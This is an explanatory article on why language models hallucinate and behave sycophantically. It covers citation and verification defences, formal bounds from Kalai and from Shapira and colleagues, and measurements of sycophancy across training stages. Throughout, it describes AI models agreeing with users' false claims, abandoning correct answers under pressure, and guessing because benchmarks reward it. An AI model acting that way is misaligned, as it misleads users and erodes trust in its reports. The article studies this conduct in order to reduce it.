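# Citation and verification methods against hallucination and sycophancy in language models

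## What hallucination, sycophancy, citation and verification mean

Hallucination and sycophancy are two ways a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, comes to state something false. A hallucinating model lacks a piece of information and invents something plausible in its place. A sycophantic model agrees with a user who is mistaken. To prevent hallucination, developers have models cite their sources, run programs that check the output, and change what training rewards. It is much less clear whether these defences also work when the false claim comes from the user. The two failures overlap, so answering that question requires careful definitions.

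One example can introduce most of the terms. Suppose someone asks a chatbot what year the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened to the public. It opened on 19 March 1932, according to the National Museum of Australia's *Sydney Harbour Bridge opens*.

### Three wrong answers about a bridge

In the simplest case, the model doesn't reliably know the date and answers "1929" in the same tone it would use for a correct date. This is a hallucination, a plausible but false statement that the user did not lead the model to make. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines the word more broadly, as "plausible but false statements generated by language models", which would include falsehoods that the user supplied. The narrower definition separates hallucination from sycophancy. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, also mention a common division into intrinsic hallucinations,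 which contradict the user's prompt, and extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. The invented 1929 is extrinsic. It would be intrinsic if the user had pasted in the museum's page and the model had still answered 1929. In either case, the model could have abstained, or declined to answer, for example by saying "I don't know".

Suppose instead that a model has learned the date and answers 1932 whenever the question is neutral. If it agrees with a user who insists on 1934, that is sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's claim, preference or self-assessment where the context calls for correction or qualification. This definition follows *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), which notes that agreement is not a fault in itself; the model should agree with a user who says 1932. Changing an answer is not a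 fault in itself either. Researchers call sycophancy regressive when a model drops a right answer under pressure, and progressive when it replaces a wrong answer with a right one. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) notes that the progressive kind is not clearly an error. A model can also be sycophantic where there is no fact to look up, for example by echoing a user's politics or calling a weak essay about the bridge excellent, but citations help most with factual sycophancy.

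A user can pressure the model before or after it answers. Prompt deference is a shift in the answer towards a view stated in the user's first message, such as "I believe it opened in 1934". Capitulation occurs when the model has already answered 1932 and drops that answer when the user objects. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) covers both cases, with a neutral version of each question for comparison. Measuring prompt deference requires the neutral version because the conversation contains no earlier answer to compare with.

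In the remaining case, the model lacks the date, the user says 1934, and the model answers 1934. The model has stated a falsehood because it lacked knowledge, as in hallucination, but the falsehood came from the user, as in sycophancy. The definitions above class this as sycophancy, though the same missing knowledge led to the answer 1929. Much of the evidence on whether one defence can work against both failures depends on this overlap. Supplying the museum's page might well correct a model that adopted 1934 because it lacked the date, but a model that already had 1932 and abandoned it did not lack information.

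To sort real cases, researchers need a working test of what a model "knows". *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* requires that the right answer be the model's most probable one and that it come up reliably over repeated tries; the 2025 paper offers this as a filter and makes no philosophical claim for it. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measure uncertainty instead. They put each multiple-choice question to a model 50 or 100 times (chatbots choose words partly at random, so answers can vary) and compute the entropy of the results,

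H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of runs that gave a particular answer. If every run gives 1932, H is 0. If half give 1932 and half 1930, H is 1 bit. Yielding to the user at H = 0 counts as pure sycophancy, and yielding at any higher value as uncertainty-driven conformity. Zero entropy only measures consistency, though. A model that answered 1930 a hundred times out of a hundred would pass as certain.

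Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, take correctness into account. They call a reasoning problem solvable for a model if it gets the answer right at least 80% of the time before any pushback, and unsolvable if it does so at most 20% of the time. They exclude problems in between. Abandoning the correct answer to a solvable problem is a "flip", and following the user on an unsolvable one is "deference". This differs from prompt deference, which depends on when the user speaks rather than on what the model can work out. A simpler scheme lets the model reply yes, no or uncertain, and counts moves from correct to incorrect separately from moves from uncertain to incorrect. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) also tracks moves from correct to uncertain, which matters because a remedy can reduce false agreement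 simply by making the model unsure of everything.

### What each stage of training rewards

A chatbot goes through several rounds of training before release, each with its own target. The early rounds penalise bad predictions, so "reward" is a loose word for them, but it conveys which behaviour a round makes more likely.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next word (strictly the next token, which may be only part of a word). The result is the base model, and it is judged at this stage by how well it fits the text. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) describes this fit as how well a probability model matches the distribution the text came from. If many documents give the opening year of the bridge, 1932 becomes the likely continuation of a sentence about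 it. For an obscure footbridge that no document dates, the likely continuation is still a year, because sentences of that form contain years.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model to follow instructions. Developers pair instructions with good responses, and the model learns to reproduce the responses. If those responses always answer confidently and adopt the user's premise, the model has no examples of abstaining or correcting the user to imitate.

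Preference alignment trains a language model on judgments of which of two responses is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these judgments to train a reward model, which scores responses by predicting which one people would prefer. The language model then generates responses, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the pairs directly, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, compared with the model before this stage. Under both methods, a model can learn to say "You're right, it was 1934" instead of correcting a wrong date if judges prefer that response, and judges are not required to check the date.

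Some developers add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the method under that name, keeps the general scheme of RLHF but replaces the reward model with a verification function. For the bridge question, the function would compare the answer with a stored "1932" and return 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. This suits mathematics, programming and short factual questions, where a program can check the answer. In this simple form, "I don't know" gets 0, the same as a wrong answer such as 1934.

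A common account traces hallucination to the reward for prediction and guessing and sycophancy to preference alignment, though researchers now dispute the second half.

### Four questions for a citation

A model that answers from its training alone works closed-book. A system with retrieval first fetches documents and gives them to the model, which can then cite them. Either kind of system can attach a wrong reference to a true sentence, such as "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932".

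First, the source may not exist. A closed-book model might credit the date to a memoir by John Bradfield, the bridge's chief engineer, that has a convincing title but is in no library. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, consider invented references relatively easy to spot, and a catalogue search or a dead link will usually expose one. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with fetched documents.) Citation existence, meaning whether the source is real and anyone can find it, is the easiest of the four to check.

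A citation supports a sentence only if the source says what the sentence claims. A real article about the joining of the Sydney Harbour Bridge's two half-arches on 19 August 1930 passes the existence test but doesn't support the claim that the bridge opened in 1932. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) counts a source P as supporting a sentence s if an ordinary listener would affirm "According to P, s". The sentence must first make sense on its own, so "it opened that year" has to become "the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932".

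A source can also support a claim only partly. The museum's page says the deck was completed in June 1931. An answer that cites the page for "traffic crossed the bridge from June 1931" uses a date from the page for a claim the page doesn't fully support. For legal citations, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *LegalCiteTrust*, divide support into fidelity, which is whether the report describes the source accurately, and applicability, which is whether the source supports the particular claim. They multiply the scores for existence, fidelity and applicability, so a zero on any of them gives the citation a score of zero, and then average over all the citations in a report. A report that cites no laws or cases receives a perfect trust score by convention, so they measure the amount of evidence separately.

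Suppose a model answers 1932 and cites the museum's page, which is real and supports the answer. The model may still have produced 1932 from its training and then searched for a document that matched. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. It is a failure of citation faithfulness, which concerns whether the model used the source to form its answer or attached it afterwards. Some systems work this way by design, writing the whole answer before searching for references. The sentence and link look the same to the reader whether or not the model used the source, so finding out requires altering the documents and checking how the answer or citation changes.

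Wallat and colleagues' formal definition of a faithful citation requires that the document be among those retrieved, support the statement and have causally affected it. Separating use from support is more helpful, because a model can use a page but misread it. If it mistakes the arch's 1930 date for the opening date and cites the museum, the citation is wrong because the page shaped the answer but doesn't support it.

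A cited source can itself be wrong. Suppose a local-history blog misprints the year of the opening as 1934, and a model retrieves the blog, relies on it, reports 1934 and cites it. The source exists, supports the sentence and shaped the answer, but the answer is false. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave truth out of their test and leave the quality of sources to separate measures. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides one such measure, rating cited pages on eight points that include factual accuracy, objectivity and freshness. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) assesses whether the type of source suits the subject, since a personal blog may be suitable for cooking but not for medicine. Suitability is only a proxy for truth, because even a museum can misprint a year that a blog gets right.

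None of these four questions is about the user's influence on the answer. If the user cites the faulty blog and the model gives in, "The bridge opened in 1934", with a link to the blog, passes the checks for existence and support. A checker can catch the user's mistake only by asking whether the source itself is accurate, which requires knowledge from outside the cited page. If the model gives in without citing anything, there is no citation to check.

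### Where a check can sit

Verification means comparing a claim or a reference with evidence, and the comparison can happen at several points between training and reading.

Verification can happen inside the model's own reasoning. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and in those steps a model can check the user's date of 1934 against other things it has learned about the bridge. The difficulty depends on the claim. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues call this difficulty verification cost and, for logic puzzles, measure it as the smallest number of clues that together rule out the answer the user is pushing. Ruling out a wrong date for a famous bridge takes one recalled fact. But a closed-book model that never learned that fact cannot get it by reasoning longer, and the user's insistence remains in the context while the model reasons.

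A separate program can do the checking instead. This verifier may simply search for a title in a catalogue, or it may be a second model that reads the passage and judges whether it implies the sentence. Depending on the design, the verifier flags the answer, sends it back for revision or blocks it. A developer can guard against sycophancy by showing the verifier only the sentence and the evidence, so that the user's pressure in the conversation can't affect it. The verifier still depends on the evidence it receives, so it will approve 1934 if it is given the blog with the misprint.

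Developers can also make the check part of the training reward. The verifier then scores practice answers, and this affects how the finished model answers even if no check runs when a user asks a question. Such training rewards only what the verifier checks. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, make this point about search agents, models that learn to look things up because a correct final answer earns a reward. That reward does not depend on whether the agent cited the passage it actually used.

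Finally, the reader can verify the answer by following the link and comparing the two. Citations exist largely for this purpose, but Seo and colleagues note that users of search-based chatbots rarely open the cited pages. Sycophancy makes this check harder to rely on, because the person who would have to open the museum's page is already sure of 1934.

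## Theory: how two training signals produce false answers

Researchers have now derived both parts of the common account mathematically. In *Nature* in 2026, Kalai and colleagues derived hallucination from next-word prediction and from tests that reward guessing, extending their 2025 preprint and an older result by two of the same authors. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived a rise in sycophancy from human preferences that lean towards agreement. The proofs have little in common, but in both the effect is larger when the model is unsure of the answer. This bears on whether one defence can work against both failures.

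### From writing text to judging it

Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model trained only on error-free documents will still produce falsehoods about anything it had no way to learn, if it fits the source of those documents well. The proof compares writing a valid text with the seemingly easier task of labelling a given text valid or invalid. It shows that a well-fitted model that is bad at labelling must also generate invalid texts.

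Take a finite collection of plausible texts and split it into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, with |V| and |E| for the number of texts in each. Training text comes from a probability distribution p that gives every error a probability of zero. The trained model has a distribution of its own, q, and its error rate is the total probability that q puts on E. Now set the model a quiz. Half the items come from p, the other half are errors picked uniformly at random, and the model labels an item valid if q gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The misclassification rate is the share of items it labels wrongly. The theorem is

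error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ is the difference between the total probability that q gives to texts above the 1/|E| threshold and the total that p gives to those same texts.

The model can lose marks on the quiz by accepting an error. Each error appears on the quiz with probability 1/(2|E|), and the model accepts it only if its probability under q is more than 1/|E|, which is twice as large. The errors it accepts therefore add at least twice as much to its error rate as to its misclassification rate.

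It can also answer wrongly by rejecting a valid text. Twice the share of the quiz lost this way equals the probability that p assigns to everything below the threshold. The total probability that q assigns to that region differs from this by δ. Valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of q's total, since the region contains at most |V| of them and q assigns each at most 1/|E|. The rest of q's total must be on errors, and adding the two kinds of mistake gives the inequality.

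Suppose a footbridge opened on some day in 1931, but the model's training data doesn't include the date. If q spreads evenly over the 365 possible dates, each gets a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels every date invalid. It classifies the errors correctly but misclassifies the true date, which gives a misclassification rate of one half. No date has a probability above the threshold, so δ is 0, and by the theorem the error rate is at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is almost the same, at 364/365.

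The argument depends on δ being small. δ is a weak measure of calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen. For example, when a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30% of those days. Pretraining drives δ down. If q gave the texts above the threshold too much total probability, scaling all their probabilities down by a common factor would improve the fit, so a model at its best fit has no such gap. In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

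### Facts that appear only once

A model can learn spelling from patterns, but it can't work out a footbridge's opening date that way. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has one right answer, chosen at random, and that the training data contain either that answer or an abstention. If the data never answer a question, the model's labels can't depend on which answer is right, so on average it mislabels half of the quiz items about that question. The error rate from unanswered questions is therefore half the probability of meeting one, and doubling it gives the full probability.

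Nobody can count the facts that a sample missed, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate their combined probability: take the share of the sample made up of items seen exactly once. If many of the species on a birdwatcher's list turned up only once, the next bird is quite likely to be a new one. The resulting bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

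where N is the number of training examples, s is the number of questions that the data answer exactly once, divided by N, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has.

Kalai and colleagues say that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. The 20% minimum is the limit for very large samples. With perfect calibration and 364 wrong dates per person, the formula gives a minimum of about 18.9% for a billion training examples and 7.7% for a million. They also construct a calibrated model whose error rate is close to the share of facts that appear exactly once, so the bound can't be made much higher.

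*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) presented the original version of the bound, in which the model produces documents with at most one fact each, and there are no questions or abstentions. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested that version on very simple models that predict each item from the one before. They trained each model on 10,000 statements about films (actor, co-star, title, director, genre, year) and varied how often facts repeated. As the share of facts that appeared only once went from 0% to 100%, hallucination rose from about 0% to about 50%. It didn't reach 100% because miscalibration, which the bound subtracts, rose too.

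Miao and Kearns then made models miscalibrated on purpose. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples cut hallucination by up to 40% without loss of accuracy, and the reduction was significant in six of eight configurations. This supports the general relation between the three quantities but does not test the inequality itself, which Miao and Kearns treat as a guide. Their paper lists its reviewers as "A.K." of OpenAI and "S.S.V." of Georgia Tech, which match the initials and affiliations of the two researchers who derived the bound.

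This explanation fits invented references badly. Authors, libraries and indexes repeat a publication's details many times, so few references should be once-seen facts, yet models have often made them up. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database. Their theorem allows for this, because a model poorly suited to the task can also mislabel texts. For example, an older kind of model that predicts each word from only the previous two has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of", and it errs on such pairs at least half the time. Kalai and Vempala see this as a reason to consult a database of facts while generating text, even one built entirely from the training data. The theory therefore supports retrieval as a defence against made-up references, but because of this weakness in models rather than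 the once-seen bound.

### Whether hallucination is unavoidable

In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable, disagreeing with a *Scientific American* article, a *Nature* news feature and a theoretical paper by Xu and colleagues, which conclude that it is. Their counterexample is a program with a fixed database of questions and answers and a calculator, which never hallucinates because it replies "I don't know" to everything else. Kalai and Vempala had already warned readers not to take their bound as proof that models must hallucinate, although their paper's title suggests this.

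The theorem allows such a program because of the δ term. In the footbridge example, suppose that "I don't know" counts as a valid reply and the model always gives it. If the training distribution always states a date, the model puts all its probability on a reply that has zero probability under p. Then δ is 1 and the right-hand side is negative, so the bound no longer excludes an error rate of zero. A model that never errs must therefore fit the training text poorly, which is why the argument applies to base models and not necessarily to the chatbots that developers make from them.

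The reply is correct but limited, because a program that answers only a fixed list of questions has little use. The preprint also cites theoretical work by Kalavasis and colleagues and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, which shows that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data will either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. A useful chatbot has to tell the questions it can answer from the ones it can't. Kalai and colleagues point out that this is sometimes easier for a small model. For example, a small model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas a model that knows a little has to work out how confident to be.

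### Why guessing scores best

After pretraining, developers train models to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests used to compare models reward guessing. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model is 10% sure of a date, stating it has an expected score of 0.1, while "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing is the better policy at any confidence above zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards, and nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, grades chat replies on a ten-point scale, but under its instructions an honest "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts.

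On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and the newer GPT-5-mini 16.0%. But o4-mini got 76.8% wrong and GPT-5-mini only 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini abstained on most of the questions. When the prompt told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% correctly and o4-mini 20.2%.

The classic remedy, from school exams, is to subtract L points for a wrong answer. If a correct answer scores 1 and abstaining scores 0, a model with confidence c has an expected score of c − L(1 − c) from answering, so it should answer only when c exceeds L/(1 + L). For a model that is 60% sure, the expected score from answering is 0.6 at L = 0 (threshold 0%), 0.2 at L = 1 (threshold 50%), and −0.6 at L = 3 (threshold 75%), so of these three cases it should abstain only at L = 3. Giving L/(1 + L) points for abstaining and no penalty for errors creates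 the same incentive.

Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the rule, which they call an open rubric. The harm from an error varies, and a made-up acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. A model can adapt to the penalty only if the prompt states it. The same model can then guess in an exam and abstain elsewhere.

They tested the idea by giving the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all frontier models at the time. Each model answered with and without a simple safeguard against hallucination, in which it writes two answers separately, judges whether they are consistent, and abstains if they aren't. The table gives average scores per question, first without the safeguard and then with it.

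| Model | Rule not stated, L = 0 | Rule not stated, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

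The first column of scores shows ordinary accuracy. The safeguard lowers every model's score there, so a developer who looks only at accuracy has a reason to leave it out. With the rule stated, the safeguard helps every time, but partly because of the design. When the stated penalty is zero, abstaining is pointless, so Kalai and colleagues had the models pick the better of their two answers instead. The safeguard therefore raises accuracy in the third column through a different procedure from the one that lowers it in the first.

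Even with the rule stated, none of the four models abstained often enough when penalties were heavy. At L = 3 and L = 9, all of them scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question. They did generally abstain more as the stated threshold rose.

Smaller models may not respond to the threshold at all. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested the rule on 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Moon also gave the models a candidate answer and its probability of being correct, so they only had to compare two numbers. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following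 the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold. A high abstention rate can therefore result from the wording of the prompt, regardless of the stakes.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) also reports that models kept answering as the penalty rose, and their scores turned negative. Explicitly instructing them to use their confidence to avoid the penalty did not help. Yet models' confidence does carry some usable signal. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the confidence of Google's Gemma 3 27B predicted when it would abstain, with a natural cut-off at about 39%. Models seem to lack a link between that signal and a threshold in the prompt. Developers could try to train this link by using the penalty as the reward, though *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes earlier attempts in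 which a single model failed to learn every threshold.

The argument about scoring is also weaker than the theorem about pretraining. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is the best policy for a test-taker who wants points. Developers plausibly then select and tune models to earn those points, but the SimpleQA experiment doesn't test this, because it changes prompts and scores without retraining any models.

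In principle, a penalty for errors would discourage sycophancy too. An answer of 1934 for the Sydney Harbour Bridge loses L points whether the model invented the year or took it from the user. But SimpleQA questions don't include a user's opinion, so a model trained on them would get no practice at resisting one.

### How preference training shifts answers towards the user

A reward model gives each response a score. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, judges prefer one response to another with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first response's score minus the second's. They prefer a response that scores 1.0 to one that scores 0.5 about 62% of the time, so even a mild preference among judges produces a difference in reward.

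Training then raises the language model's average reward while keeping it near its starting point. It maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution over answers has moved from the starting one, and a larger β means that training pushes harder. The exact solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(βr) and divides by Z, the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

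Now let A be 1 for an answer that endorses the user's false belief and 0 for one that doesn't. After training, the rate of agreement is the starting model's average of A × e^(βr), divided by Z. Before training, it was the average of A. Subtracting the old rate from the new one gives the theorem of Shapira and colleagues:

change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z,

with the covariance taken over the starting model's answers. Since Z is positive, agreement with the false belief rises exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average e^(βr) than the rest.

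Suppose a user writes that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1934, and 30% of the starting model's answers agree. Let agreeing answers earn a reward of 1.0 and correcting answers 0.5, and let β be 2. The weights are e² ≈ 7.39 and e¹ ≈ 2.72, so the new rate of agreement is

0.3 × 7.39 / (0.3 × 7.39 + 0.7 × 2.72) ≈ 0.54.

If only 1% of answers agreed initially, the same calculation gives 2.7%. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.72 in both cases, but odds that start at 1 to 99 remain small. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model that is confident regardless of what the user believes hardly shifts at all. Strong enough training can still cause a large shift, however. At β = 10, the odds grow by a factor of e⁵ ≈ 148, and the 1% becomes 60%.

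The formula also suggests how documents in the prompt could reduce sycophancy. If including the museum's page lowers the starting model's agreement with the user from 30% to 1%, and the rewards stay the same, the trained model agrees 2.7% of the time instead of 54%. The reward would still favour agreement, but from a lower starting rate. If the starting model ignores the page, the trained model still agrees 54% of the time.

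When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so agreement rises if agreeing answers earn more reward on average than correcting ones. In the bridge example, this approximation predicts a rise of 21 percentage points, while the exact rise is 24. When β is large, comparing averages can give the wrong prediction because a few answers with very high rewards dominate. Shapira and colleagues construct such a case. As a numerical illustration, suppose all agreeing answers earn 1, while 95% of correcting answers earn 0 and 5% earn 4. Agreeing answers have the higher average, 1 against 0.2. Training with β = 0.5 raises agreement from 30% to 35%, but training with β = 1 lowers it from 30% to 24%.

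The gap in reward between agreeing and correcting answers comes from comparisons in which judges saw one of each. Shapira and colleagues average the log-odds that judges prefer the agreeing answer. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the judges, this average equals the gap in mean reward. Agreeing answers can therefore win most comparisons without having the higher mean reward. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% win only 1% of the time. Judges then favour agreement in 54% of comparisons, but its mean reward is slightly lower than that of correction.

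Judges may lean that way because they find agreement kinder or more supportive, even when they know the user is wrong. They may also share the user's mistake and choose the answer that looks accurate to them. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared mistakes are the biggest problem when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, but they don't test this. If they are right, showing judges a source for the correct date should help with shared mistakes, but help less when judges choose agreement out of kindness.

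### A penalty that cancels the rise

Since the rise comes from the reward, a developer can cancel it by subtracting an amount λ from the reward of every answer that endorses a false belief. Let m₁ be the average of e^(βr) over agreeing answers and m₀ the average over the others. The penalty multiplies m₁ by e^(−βλ). Agreement stays at its starting level when e^(−βλ) × m₁ = m₀, which gives

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀),

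or zero if m₁ is already the smaller of the two. In the bridge example λ = ½ × ln(e²/e¹) = 0.5, exactly the gap between the rewards, and agreement stays at 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that this solution is the closest, in KL, to the result of ordinary training among all those that don't raise agreement. In that sense it gives up as little as possible of whatever else the model learned from the judges.

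The penalty prevents a rise but does not reduce the original 30%. Applying it during training requires knowing whether a response agrees with the user's belief and whether that belief is false. Agreement is hard for a detector to recognise when a response endorses a belief only through its framing, and a model trained to score well may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. A verifier with access to evidence could establish that 1934 is wrong, in which case a tool built to catch invented facts would also directly help reduce sycophancy.

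Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. They cite a 2024 study in which Papadatos and Freedman subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward. Using this adjusted reward to select the best-scoring of several answers from a model reduced sycophancy. No one has yet tested whether the minimal penalty preserves more of a model's other abilities than a cruder one.

### What the experiments measured

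Shapira and colleagues tested the step from reward to behaviour. They used factual questions in which the user either suggests an answer, which covers prompt deference, or challenges the model's own ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"), which covers capitulation. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 responses under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate, and publicly available reward models scored all 128. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the responses written to support the user scored higher on average. The share was slightly higher for challenges than for suggestions, and similar across three reward models of very different sizes.

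That figure also means correction earned the higher reward on most prompts. Because the two sets of responses came from different instructions, the reward scores may partly reflect tone or length, which Shapira and colleagues acknowledge they did not control for.

Next they had a second model, one that had been through SFT, answer each prompt several times and kept the answer with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the selected one more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the rest. This outcome was nearly guaranteed, since the same reward model both sorted the prompts and picked the answers. The result does show that the reward model's preference, measured on instructed responses, carries over to answers that another model gives without such instructions. The only evidence from actual training compares that SFT model with a version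 of it after RLHF. The RLHF version was more sycophantic, but one pair of models can't show how general the effect is.

### From an ideal policy to a training run

The covariance theorem describes the exact solution to an optimisation problem in which the model can set its answers to each prompt independently, but a real network uses the same weights for every prompt. If judges rightly reward agreement when users are correct, the network might learn to agree in general. Sycophancy could then rise even on prompts where the reward favours correction, although the theorem, applied to those prompts alone, would predict a fall.

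Real training also stops before reaching the exact solution, and real reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that both could alter the predicted effect. There is no simple way to determine which β a finished model corresponds to, so the formula gives the direction of a change more readily than its size.

Finally, the theorem describes how preference training changes a model's starting rate of agreement, such as 30%, but doesn't explain where that rate came from. A model could have learned the habit from its pretraining text or from the examples in SFT, in which case preference training would only add to it or even reduce it. Finding out which happens in real models requires measuring the rate after each training stage.

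## Measurements across training stages and inside models

A few developers publish a copy of their model, called a checkpoint, after each stage of training. Researchers can give every checkpoint the same questions to find out when a behavior appears. In late 2026, two groups did this for sycophancy, and a third looked for its sources in preference data, grading rules and user profiles. Their results weaken the common explanation that models learn to agree because people prefer agreement.

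### The evidence behind the standard view

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024) provides the main evidence for that account. The study used 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful response in each pair. GPT-4 compared the responses on 23 features, such as truthfulness and politeness, and a regression estimated how much each feature affected the workers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors, though no feature changed a response's chance of being picked by more than about 6 percentage points. The workers also favoured truthful responses.

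Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They gave it 266 misconceptions, each with a persuasive response that agreed with the user and others that corrected the user. The model scored the agreeing response above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the facts above the agreeing response, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response still scored higher 45% of the time. The test was demanding because the agreeing responses were the best of 4,096 attempts.

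As reinforcement learning proceeded, Claude 2 tailored its feedback more to what users liked and repeated their mistakes more often. But it was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues concluded that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed too, though they had no measurements from those stages.

### Sycophancy at every checkpoint

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy across training stages in three families of open models: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion). They used three benchmarks. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user argues for a wrong one. In an opinion test by Perez and colleagues, users describe their background and beliefs, then ask for the model's view on politics, philosophy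 or language research. A neutral model would agree with the user half the time. ELEPHANT scores advice on personal problems for emotional validation, vagueness and acceptance of the user's assumptions. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses at each checkpoint.

| Benchmark | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference alignment | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval (rebuttals) | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
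| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez (opinions) | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT (advice) | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Every model's score after SFT was at least 92% of its score after preference alignment. Preference alignment raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, three of them in OLMo 3, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest later increase came from RLVR, which raised OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions from 81.8% to 93.5%, even though rewarding checkable answers has no obvious connection with a user's politics.

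Preference alignment raised Tülu 3's agreement with opinions from 84.8% to 92.0%. This is a larger change than it looks, because the share of responses that disagreed with the user fell by almost half, from 15.2% to 8.0%. Even so, the big jumps in the advice scores all came before preference alignment.

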